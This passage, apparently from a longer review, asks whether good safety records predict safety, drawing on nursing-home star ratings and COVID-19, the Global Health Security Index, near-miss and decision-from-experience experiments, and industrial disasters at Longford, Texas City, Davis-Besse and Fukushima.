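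The reviewers found five studies in which nursing homes with more stars had fewer cases, but they had doubts about all five. Two covered only California and did not account for local infection rates. Another came from the federal agency that awards the stars, and it used ratings from January 2021. By then, a bad outbreak could already have lowered a home's rating.

A third weak case is *Association Between CMS Quality Ratings and COVID-19 Outbreaks in Nursing Homes*, a study of West Virginia in the spring of 2020. Half of the 14 homes with outbreaks had one star, although only 20 of the state's 123 homes did. None of the 18 five-star homes had an outbreak, but neither did any of the 34 two-star homes. Yu, Qiu and Rose (2021), in *Higher Star, Better Performance in US Nursing Homes during the Covid-19 Pandemic?*, studied 13,494 homes nationwide and also found that higher-rated homes did better,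 but they do not list local infection among their controls.

However, counting studies for and against can hide a small effect, such as a 15 per cent difference that lasts a few months and appears only after the virus has entered a home. Most of the reviewed studies ended before July 2020. Many measured only whether the virus got in, and Cronin and Evans found no effect on that either. Konetzka and colleagues included an early version of Cronin and Evans's study but did not count it among the five.

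The largest recent study also had a negative result, but its methods make it hard to interpret. Bharadwaj and Ali (2026), in *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care*, followed 15,416 homes from May 2020 to June 2023, with about 2.4 million weekly observations. They found no clear relationship between the components of the star rating and infections or deaths, and they call the system unreliable. However, some individual measures were linked to outcomes, including staffing and vaccination, and homes where inspectors had found more health deficiencies had more infections.

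The null result for the stars is only limited evidence against them. Bharadwaj and Ali entered the stars in a model that already contained a summary of 30 other measures, chosen for their links to the outcomes. The stars summarise much of the same information, so the model mainly tests whether they add anything to it. The study also used machine learning to fill in a lot of missing data, and some results, including the link between residents' vaccination and infections, have a plus sign in the text and a minus sign in the tables. The finding about deficiencies is plausible and fits the working paper, which favours inspection results, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

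For a family choosing a nursing home in the spring of 2020, the home's size and the number of cases in its county would have been more useful than its star rating.

### Scoring countries

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in 2019. Researchers check public documents to see, for instance, whether a country has a national plan for health emergencies, laboratories that can test for important diseases and enough hospital beds. The index has 37 indicators in six categories.

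The index therefore mostly measures capacities, unlike the nursing-home stars, which depend heavily on what has gone wrong in a home. A country can earn points for a plan it has never used. The index's designers did not build it to forecast deaths, and Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, call it "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation". Still, a preparedness score would be of little use if it gave no information about the next pandemic, and COVID-19 provided a test within months.

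At first the index seemed to have failed badly. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores reported more infections and deaths. The United States had the highest score and one of the worst outbreaks.

Much of the paradox came from how countries count deaths. Countries with good laboratories detect and record more of their COVID-19 deaths than countries with few tests, which miss most of them. Ledesma and colleagues cite estimates that some countries with weak surveillance undercounted deaths by a factor of 50 or more. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what is normal for the period, because it doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the virus.

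Age was the other problem. Rich countries tend to have high scores and old populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. Ledesma and colleagues handled this by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

$$\text{CMR}_c = \frac{E_c}{\sum_i u_i\, p_{ic}}$$

CMR is the comparative mortality ratio. $E_c$ is the number of excess deaths in country $c$, $u_i$ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group $i$, and $p_{ic}$ is the number of people of that age in country $c$. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many excess deaths as expected for its age structure.

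An invented example shows how much age structure can matter. Suppose the reference death rate is 1 per 1,000 for people under 65 and 20 per 1,000 for older people. Two countries each have a million inhabitants and 3,900 excess deaths. In the first, 5 per cent of people are over 65, so we would expect 950 + 1,000 = 1,950 deaths, and the ratio of excess to expected deaths is 2. In the second, 20 per cent are over 65, so we would expect 800 + 4,000 = 4,800 deaths, and the ratio is about 0.8. The two countries have the same crude death rate, but the first did far worse after accounting for age.

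Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the adjustment for age structure, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. The relationship remained after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income per person. A score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

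### How far to trust the re-analysis

This result depends on which estimates of deaths are used. Many countries in Africa and Asia don't register deaths reliably, so researchers estimate excess mortality there with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the index and deaths disappeared, because the institute's estimates for countries with low scores are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's.

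Ledesma and colleagues defend their choice of model by arguing that the other two may rely too heavily on official COVID-19 deaths, which poor countries undercount. Postmortem studies in Africa support the claim about undercounting. One in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figure. But a model has to estimate missing deaths from other facts about a country. If any of those facts reflect how well the country is run, some of the correlation with preparedness comes from the model and not from the pandemic. It is safer to conclude that the early paradox has disappeared than that the index predicts how well countries handle a pandemic.

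Some of the re-analysis's eight authors also had a stake in the outcome. Three worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. One of those three, Jessica Bell, and another author, Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University, had co-written the reports that presented the index in 2019 and 2021. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and they did publish the failed replication, but it is a reason to give that replication at least as much weight as their conclusion that the study "confirms the expected relationship to preparedness".

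Iceland, Australia and New Zealand all had age-adjusted death ratios among the four lowest of the 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues credit strong leadership and quick, well-coordinated responses. But all three are also island countries, which makes it easier to control who comes in. Adjusting for income does not remove this confounder, and three countries are too few to show how much of their success was due to skill.

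Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled death counts altogether. They kept only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, and used the trend up to 2019 to work out how many deaths each would normally have had. They then calculated

$$\text{excess mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{observed deaths} - \text{expected deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}}$$

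Dividing by expected deaths deals with part of the age problem, since an old population has more deaths every year.

Countries with higher scores had significantly lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues looked separately at advanced economies and emerging markets, the link weakened, and in most years it was not significant in either group. Advanced economies averaged 58 points on the index and emerging markets 47, and the emerging markets had more excess deaths. The correlation across all 59 countries therefore mainly reflects the difference between the two groups. The same kind of pattern made low injury rates appear to be linked to greater danger in American chemical plants.

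Some weakening is expected when a small sample is split. At least one group has 29 countries or fewer, and a correlation among 29 countries must reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. Scores also vary less within a group, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The study suggests that knowing which countries were rich would have predicted most of what the index predicted, but it does not prove that preparedness is useless among similar countries.

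### General capacity and specific preparation

Jang and colleagues interpret the index more as a marker of broader strengths, such as stable institutions, than as a measure of pandemic preparation. As a rough test of this, the table shows how some of the index's components correlate with Ledesma and colleagues' age-adjusted death ratio.

| Part of the index | Correlation with death ratio |
|---|---|
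| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Planning for health emergencies | −0.27 |
| Real-time disease surveillance | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Practising the response plans | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 (not significant) |

Government effectiveness means how well a government makes and carries out policies, and whether its officials are accountable. On its own it accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in death ratios, while the whole index accounts for 15 per cent. It isn't specific to viruses, and it is closer to a record than the rest of the index because judging it means looking at how a government does its everyday work.

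It belongs to a broader category called risk environment, which covers political stability, social conditions and infrastructure. Risk environment was the only one of the six categories that still predicted fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used mortality figures from the WHO and *The Economist*. Jang and colleagues put all six categories into a single model for 2021, which also accounted for whether each country was an advanced economy, and risk environment was one of only two that were significant. This is the firmest result about countries because two research groups found it using different death counts.

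These numbers are weaker evidence for general competence than they appear, because general competence may be measured more accurately than specific preparation. A researcher can check whether a country has published an emergency plan, but not whether health officials have read it. If the index measures actual preparation poorly, preparation will look unimportant even if it saves many lives. In addition, the second significant category in Jang and colleagues' model was early detection, which is a form of specific preparation. Ledesma and colleagues found that emergency planning still predicted somewhat fewer deaths after they adjusted for income.

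Countries with effective governments also tend to be richer and healthier. After adjustment for income, a government effectiveness score five points higher was still associated with a death ratio 0.21 lower. Many other possible confounders remain, such as public trust, since people who trust their government may follow its advice and also make it more effective. The correlations may be good enough for forecasting, but they don't show that raising a government's general effectiveness would prepare a country for the next pandemic.

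The evidence from countries seems to support the idea that general competence matters much more strongly than the evidence from nursing homes does, partly because countries differ from each other so much more. The gap between the best- and worst-run governments is enormous, while even a one-star American nursing home has licensed nurses, federal inspectors and a hospital within reach. A measure of general quality can separate very different institutions and still be of little help in ranking similar ones, which is what most real choices involve. Jang and colleagues' results within income groups are consistent with this.

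The two kinds of measure diverged widely for the United States, which ranked first in the world on the index as a whole but 30th on risk environment among the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study. States adopted different policies, early rules held back testing, and officials gave mixed messages. Forty of the 57 countries had lower age-adjusted death ratios.

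## Experiments on near misses and rare events

Because of confounding, the records of mines, banks and nursing homes can't show whether a good record itself makes people less careful. Experiments can avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning people to two groups that face the same decision and differ only in how things turned out last time.

### Judging a decision by its result

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. The NASA participants showed this pattern as well as the students, so working with dangerous technology did not prevent it.

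Psychologists call the broader tendency outcome bias, which means that people think better of a decision when it turns out well, even if they know the odds. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Participants then learned that his physician had decided to operate and whether the operation had succeeded. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they rated the physician's decision an average of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

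Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before rating it, so they knew about the 8 per cent. Most also thought they *should* take the outcome into account, which suggests that many did so on principle rather than by mistake. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

Judging decisions by their results is often sensible, because an outsider who can't see how an institution makes decisions has to learn something from its record. But this approach fails when the odds are already known, and it fails worst for near misses, where the details of the event show how close the failure was. Aiyer and colleagues used a single medical scenario and told every participant an outcome, so they can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

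### What people risk after a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley next tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants ran a simulated rover and decided how much risk to its wheels to accept. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group was also given a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Some of that extra boldness could be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a manoeuvre fails 5 per cent of the time or 25 per cent of the time, which makes the expected risk 15 per cent. After three safe attempts, the probability that the lower figure is right rises to

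$$\frac{0.95^3}{0.95^3 + 0.75^3} \approx 0.67$$

and the expected risk falls to about 11.6 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and found that it did not fit well. People who had read about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. This would make complacency hard for an auditor to detect. Staff who have become more willing to run a risk might still quote the same probability for it as before.

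However, the comparison group knew nothing about past missions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of near misses from that of ordinary successes. This may not matter much for the question of how a clean record affects people, since participants in the rating study treated near misses and successes alike.

The same researchers found a similar effect with natural hazards. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that information about earlier near misses lowers people's sense of danger. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after near misses involving floods or hurricanes.

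But some near misses have the opposite effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, traced the difference to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, while those who see a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. If trees happen to divert a mudslide from a house, the family may conclude that the house is safe. If the mud also crushes the garage, they see the same escape as a warning, because visible harm makes people think about what else could have happened.

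Dillon believes that near misses influence people mainly by changing how bad they imagine the consequences would be, and much less by changing how likely they think the event is. If so, the wording of an incident report could matter a good deal. Recording a gas leak as "no injuries, no damage" presents it as proof of resilience, while recording how many people a spark would have killed presents it as a warning. Two plants that record the same number of near misses could therefore learn opposite lessons from them.

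Results from other researchers are mixed. In one of the two experiments in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, people who had experienced a near miss chose safer responses when the choice was presented in terms of gains. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which close calls made farmers more cautious and some in which they made farmers less cautious. Dillon also describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions. By contrast, *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites a study of California's Loma Prieta earthquake, in which residents who had escaped serious damage tended to expect little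 harm from later threats too.

A good run of outcomes can make people careless, but not reliably. Even a reliable effect would not establish the reversal hypothesis, because the experiments give similar people different histories, while institutions with good and bad records also differ in other ways. A careful company that relaxes a little after ten years without an incident may still be safer than a careless one that never relaxed because it had incidents every year.

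### Learning the odds from experience

An institution may run a risk for years without seeing a near miss or any other sign of danger. A different set of experiments tests how people in that position judge the risk.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between simple gambles. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and could press them as often as they liked to see sample results before making one choice for real money.

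In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, because

$$0.10 \times (-32) + 0.90 \times 0 = -3.2$$

Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss over the gamble, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned from the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

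The students typically pressed each button about seven times. The chance of seeing no large loss in seven draws is $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent. Of the 25 students who sampled this gamble, 12 saw the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose to gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six chose to gamble.

The students may have weighed what they saw correctly but seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar, who put the difference down to sampling error. An institution can reduce sampling error by collecting more data or borrowing someone else's. But Hertwig and colleagues found that the later half of each student's samples predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, while the earlier half predicted 59 per cent. Someone who relies on recent results will usually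 neglect a rare event even after seeing it, because it is unlikely to have happened lately, so more data would only partly reduce the problem.

The basic finding has held up well. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports from a meta-analysis that choices from description and from experience differ by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and the other risky, but by only 7 points when both are risky.

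Real catastrophes are far rarer than the events in these gambles, so experience is an even poorer guide to them. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 measles, mumps and rubella vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a seizure that affects two children in 10,000. Like the doctor, most managers of hazardous plants have to weigh written warnings against years of uneventful work. Hertwig and Wulff find that people often give more weight to their experience. A warning influences people more if they receive it before they start making decisions than after a run of safe outcomes, which is a reason to warn an institution about a new technology before it starts using it.

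Bad experiences can instead make people more cautious, as the idea that a bad record forces reform would predict. People who live through an economic depression take fewer financial risks afterwards. Hertwig and Wulff also mention that observers credit South Korea's fast response to COVID-19 to its blundering response to MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. But the caution can fade. After a severe collision, young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months, but this risky driving rebounded in the third month, though not to its earlier level. A study of 1,300 settlements found that people moved back towards the river in the second generation after a major flood. The reaction can also be delayed. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which compares people with AI agents, describes earlier experiments in which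 people's sensitivity to a rare event dropped for about three rounds after it happened and peaked only 12 to 15 rounds after it. An overseer who checks for reform straight after an accident, or only once, could easily get the wrong impression.

Hertwig and Wulff call this research "mute" on risks that nobody has experienced or described. The students didn't know the odds, but they knew there were two buttons and that each produced gains or losses. An institution facing a truly novel risk may not understand its options even that well.

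### Training and unlike tasks

The general-competence hypothesis also depends on whether people who have learned to handle one problem do better at a different one. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century without settling it. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers disagreed because they meant different things by "far" transfer. They proposed nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the old one. Three concern what people learned and how they must use it, and six concern the setting, including the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed and whether people work alone or together. If a refinery crew practises for fires and faces a cyberattack two years later, the place and the colleagues are the same, but the problem belongs to a different field and the training is two years old. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer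 under some conditions, but many of the most important combinations of dimensions had not been tested.

Later reviews of cognitive training are discouraging. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined many earlier meta-analyses. Working-memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks but had little or no effect on reasoning or language. Once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the effect on tasks unlike the training was zero. The same was true of training with video games, music and chess.

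These programmes try to strengthen basic mental abilities, whereas a good safety record is more likely to rest on specific knowledge and methods. Experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested something closer to that. They asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. About 30% did after reading a story about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, and about 75% did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many of those who read the story had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice that it applied. An organisation with an excellent method for one hazard could likewise fail to apply it to a new one unless something prompts its staff to try it.

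### From individuals to organisations

Nearly all of these experiments tested individuals, on tasks that lasted minutes and had small stakes. In the gamble worked through above, the worst possible loss was 64 cents. An organisation's incident databases, second opinions and risk staff could correct an individual's mistake, but its bonuses, deadlines and superiors who like good news could make the mistake worse, as in the normalisation of deviance at NASA. Dillon names group decisions as an open question, since nobody knows which experience will prevail when some members of a group have had reassuring near misses and others alarming ones.

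How well a group judges a rare risk probably depends largely on what its members share. Suppose 11 people each sample the 10 per cent gamble seven times. Each person has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss, but if they pool their 77 draws, the chance that the group has never seen it is about 0.03 per cent ($0.9^{77}$). If they share only their conclusions and take a vote, the group can do worse than its members. If each person independently chose the gamble 72 per cent of the time, as the students did, a majority would choose it about 94 per cent of the time.

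## Case histories of operators: refineries and nuclear plants

Official inquiries can establish what people inside an institution knew before a disaster and what they did about it, which experiments and accident statistics mostly can't. Investigators can demand emails, budgets and testimony that no academic would get to see. But they usually start only after something has gone wrong, so they rarely study plants where people ignored similar warnings and nothing happened.

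Bayes' rule shows why this matters. The risk of disaster at a plant with some warning sign is

$$P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{warning}) = P(\text{disaster}) \times \frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{disaster})}{P(\text{warning})}$$

Suppose 90 per cent of plants that explode have an internal memo predicting trouble. If 10 per cent of all plants have such a memo, a plant with one is nine times as likely to explode as the average plant. If 60 per cent do, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Inquiries provide evidence about how many exploded plants had memos but almost none about how many plants have them overall, so their reports would look equally damning in both cases.

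Hindsight also makes it easier to pick out the warnings that mattered. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it, and concedes that this requires speculating about what would have happened otherwise. An accident can have any number of causes in this sense, so people have to choose among them. Hopkins found that at the inquiry into the explosion, the company blamed its operators, the workers' lawyers blamed the company, and the state government denied that its regulations played any part. The commissioners used the term "real causes" for those that created legal liability.

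### Longford

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, ran three gas plants at Longford in the state of Victoria. According to Hopkins, it had cut the rate of injuries that keep people off work "effectively to zero". On 25 September 1998 an explosion at the oldest plant killed two workers and injured eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the loss of gas affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, and many people had no gas for 19 days.

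The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which drew on a 1999 Royal Commission, explains what happened. Pumps that circulated warm oil stopped in the morning, and staff could not restart them for hours. A vessel that normally operated at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle. When warm oil flowed back in, the vessel cracked and released a cloud of gas, which drifted to a heater with an open flame.

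Esso's method for finding this kind of danger was a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell. Esso had done such studies at the other two plants and budgeted for one at the oldest plant every year from 1995 to 1998, but never carried it out. A more limited risk assessment in 1994 left out low temperatures and lost flows because the assessors expected the full study to cover them. The Royal Commission thought it "inconceivable" that the study would have missed the factors that contributed to the accident.

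On 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion, the plant lost its flow of warm oil in a similar way. The vessels stayed just warm enough to avoid becoming brittle, and nobody filed a report. The Royal Commission found that staff rarely if ever reported such upsets unless the upset injured someone or damaged property. Staff had also become used to running the plant with alarms sounding, because many were active at any one time.

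Esso's focus on injuries may have made the explosion more likely. Hopkins reports that the company ranked repairs by whether a breakdown might cause slips, trips and falls. A safety-critical valve therefore stayed broken for two weeks, and a mistake in working around it by hand started the chain of events that led to the explosion. This is a plausible example of a safety programme taking effort away from a worse danger, but it is harder to say how much the focus on injuries mattered compared with cost-cutting. Hopkins also blames cost-cutting for the missing hazard study and for Esso's decision to move its engineers to Melbourne, though the Royal Commission found no satisfactory explanation for the study's absence.

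The judge who sentenced Esso for breaking safety laws said that only one man had understood the danger that morning, a maintenance fitter who saw how cold the equipment was and rode away just before the explosion, although a production co-ordinator also testified that he had realised the steel might fracture. The fitter had learned in the Navy what cold does to steel, and that knowledge applied just as well at a gas plant, but Esso's practice at preventing falls did not help with this danger.

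### Texas City

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting senior executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". A contractor had fallen to his death there two months earlier, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) counts 23 deaths at the site in the 30 years before the March 2005 explosion, three of them in 2004.

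Texas City had a good score on one measure but was doing badly on most things that mattered, so it is misleading to describe it as a refinery with a good record that had a disaster. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, also called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, obtained figures showing 399 leaks and other escapes of material at the refinery in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Anyone who had looked at leaks or deaths would have had reason to worry. The case therefore fits an explanation based on general competence better than people usually assume.

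At least one process indicator improved, however. The panel's figures for overdue equipment inspections at Texas City fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, despite a small rise in the last year. An overseer who had chosen that measure instead would have seen the refinery improve in most years before the explosion.

The explosion followed a pattern that staff had come to accept. Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in that tower had risen above the range of the main level gauge, but operators had not reported this. Eight earlier incidents had involved the stack and its drum, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

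Managers had also received more general warnings. A 2002 study raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" but rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

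The last of these is less impressive than it seems. At 23 deaths in 30 years, and assuming that they occurred independently, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months was

$$1 - e^{-23/30} \approx 0.54$$

and over 18 months it was about 68 per cent. (It would be somewhat lower if several people had died in the same accident.) The plan's authors could have made their prediction from the site's history alone, without any insight into towers or vent stacks. A better candidate for real foresight is an email of February 2005, in which the manager in charge of health and safety wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening".

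A BP vice-president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates were improving. This is more direct evidence than most that a good record can do harm, although the executive was explaining a failure after the fact. The government's workplace safety agency made a similar mistake. It chose which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates and did not prioritize planned process safety inspections at the refinery. After the explosion, it found 301 serious violations and imposed a $21 million fine.

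Bonuses at the refinery provide a small test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. In 2003 BP removed the completion rate for process safety tasks from the bonus formula, leaving the injury rate as the only safety measure. The completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the change. Other things changed at the same time, including budgets and leadership, so the bonus formula may explain only part of the fall.

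The two inquiries disagree somewhat about cost-cutting. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that years of it had left the refinery vulnerable. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, but its terms of reference barred it from assigning blame. Total maintenance spending had risen by 33 per cent in 2003 and 2004, though much of that went on breakdowns.

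After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, the British regulator had already reported that injury rates were a poor guide to major hazards and that the company had drawn false reassurance from them. BP's chief executive promised that the company would learn from the incidents, yet many managers interviewed after Texas City knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth. As with NASA's two shuttle losses, the earlier accidents had not led to enough reform.

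### Davis-Besse

Nuclear regulators look beyond workers' falls when they measure safety. In 2000 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission began publishing colour-coded indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, availability of safety equipment and reactor coolant leaks. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio run by FirstEnergy, scored green, the best colour, on all of them.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle there found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than 16 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

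The indicators had not revealed the hole partly because they measured the wrong thing. The leak was well below the legal limit, so the coolant indicator stayed green. The indicators also barely distinguished between plants, since nearly every indicator at nearly every American reactor was green. By the formula above, a green rating shared by almost all plants can hardly change the estimated risk at any of them.

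More specific signs were available. From 1999, rust particles clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors, and staff had to change the filters as often as every other day instead of about once a month. Photographs from April 2000 show rust-coloured deposits running down the reactor lid. Staff left some of these deposits in place, so they could not inspect the metal underneath.

Unlike most case histories, Davis-Besse has a comparison group. Other American reactors of the same broad type had cracked nozzles, but inspections after the discovery found no similar cavity at any of them. The combination of cracks, persistent rust and uncleaned deposits was therefore a much rarer warning than cracks alone. An inspector would have needed to understand corrosion to see why the rust mattered, and could not have learned this from the overall scores.

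In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, the commission asked operators how thoroughly they had inspected their reactor lids. FirstEnergy's answers made its inspections sound better than they were, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements. Commission staff had drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant by the end of 2001 but let it run until mid-February 2002. The commission's inspector general found that this decision was strongly influenced by a wish to spare the company expense.

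### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into several nuclear plants. At Fukushima Daiichi, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the water flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre, shut down safely.

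TEPCO had a record of dishonesty. In August 2002 the Japanese regulator disclosed 29 suspected cases of false inspection records at three TEPCO plants, many involving cracks in reactor parts. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by the following April it had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. In 2007 TEPCO admitted to many more cases of falsified data, going back to 1977. TEPCO's handling of its tsunami estimates supports the view that a company willing to hide cracks would also neglect the risk of a tsunami.

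| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the main site above the sea | 10 m (reactors 1–4) | 14.8 m |
| Wave estimate when planned | 3.1 m | about 3 m |
| Official estimate in 2002 | 5.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Tsunami in 2011 | about 14–15 m | about 13 m |
| External power lines still working | none | one of five |

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. They based this on a government research body's view that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench. Executives asked an engineering society to study the question further instead of starting work on new defences. TEPCO did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

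But the most important difference between the two plants, their height above the sea, was decided decades earlier. TEPCO's site was originally a bluff about 35 metres high. In the 1960s the company cut it down to 10 metres, which put the reactors on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump sea water. At Tohoku Electric, a former vice-president, Yanosuke Hirai, argued for a higher site because tsunamis had struck the region in earlier centuries. The company chose 14.8 metres, although it estimated at the time that a tsunami would reach only about 3 metres. That was good judgement about one particular danger, in a region where people had long remembered it. The known falsifications all happened after TEPCO chose its site, so they could not have caused that choice.

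The high site also made it easier for Tohoku Electric to behave well later. Its tsunami estimates rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, but both were below the level of the plant, so the company could accept them without admitting that the whole site might flood. For TEPCO, accepting an estimate of 15.7 metres would have meant building expensive defences and perhaps shutting reactors during construction. Nobody knows what Tohoku Electric would have done with the same estimate at a plant 10 metres above the sea.

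Luck also helped. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, so the tsunami stopped less than a metre below the main site. Seawater still reached a basement and disabled some of the backup power for one reactor. If the wave had been slightly higher, people might now cite Onagawa as a second example of corporate failure.

The strongest evidence that corporate character alone does not determine how a plant handles a disaster comes from TEPCO's other plants. TEPCO had also falsified records at Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi. Daini stood 12 metres above the sea, faced a smaller tsunami than Daiichi and kept one external power line. Its staff laid about nine kilometres of cable, mostly by hand, to restore cooling, and brought all four reactors to a safe state within days. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the third plant in the falsification scandal, the reactors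 had shut down safely in 2007 during an earthquake stronger than their designers had allowed for. In response, TEPCO built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi, which staff relied on in 2011.

When the government ordered power companies to search their files in 2006, Tohoku Electric was among those that admitted to concealing past problems. TEPCO's misconduct was more extensive, but judging Japanese utilities only by whether they had ever hidden anything would not have distinguished the two.

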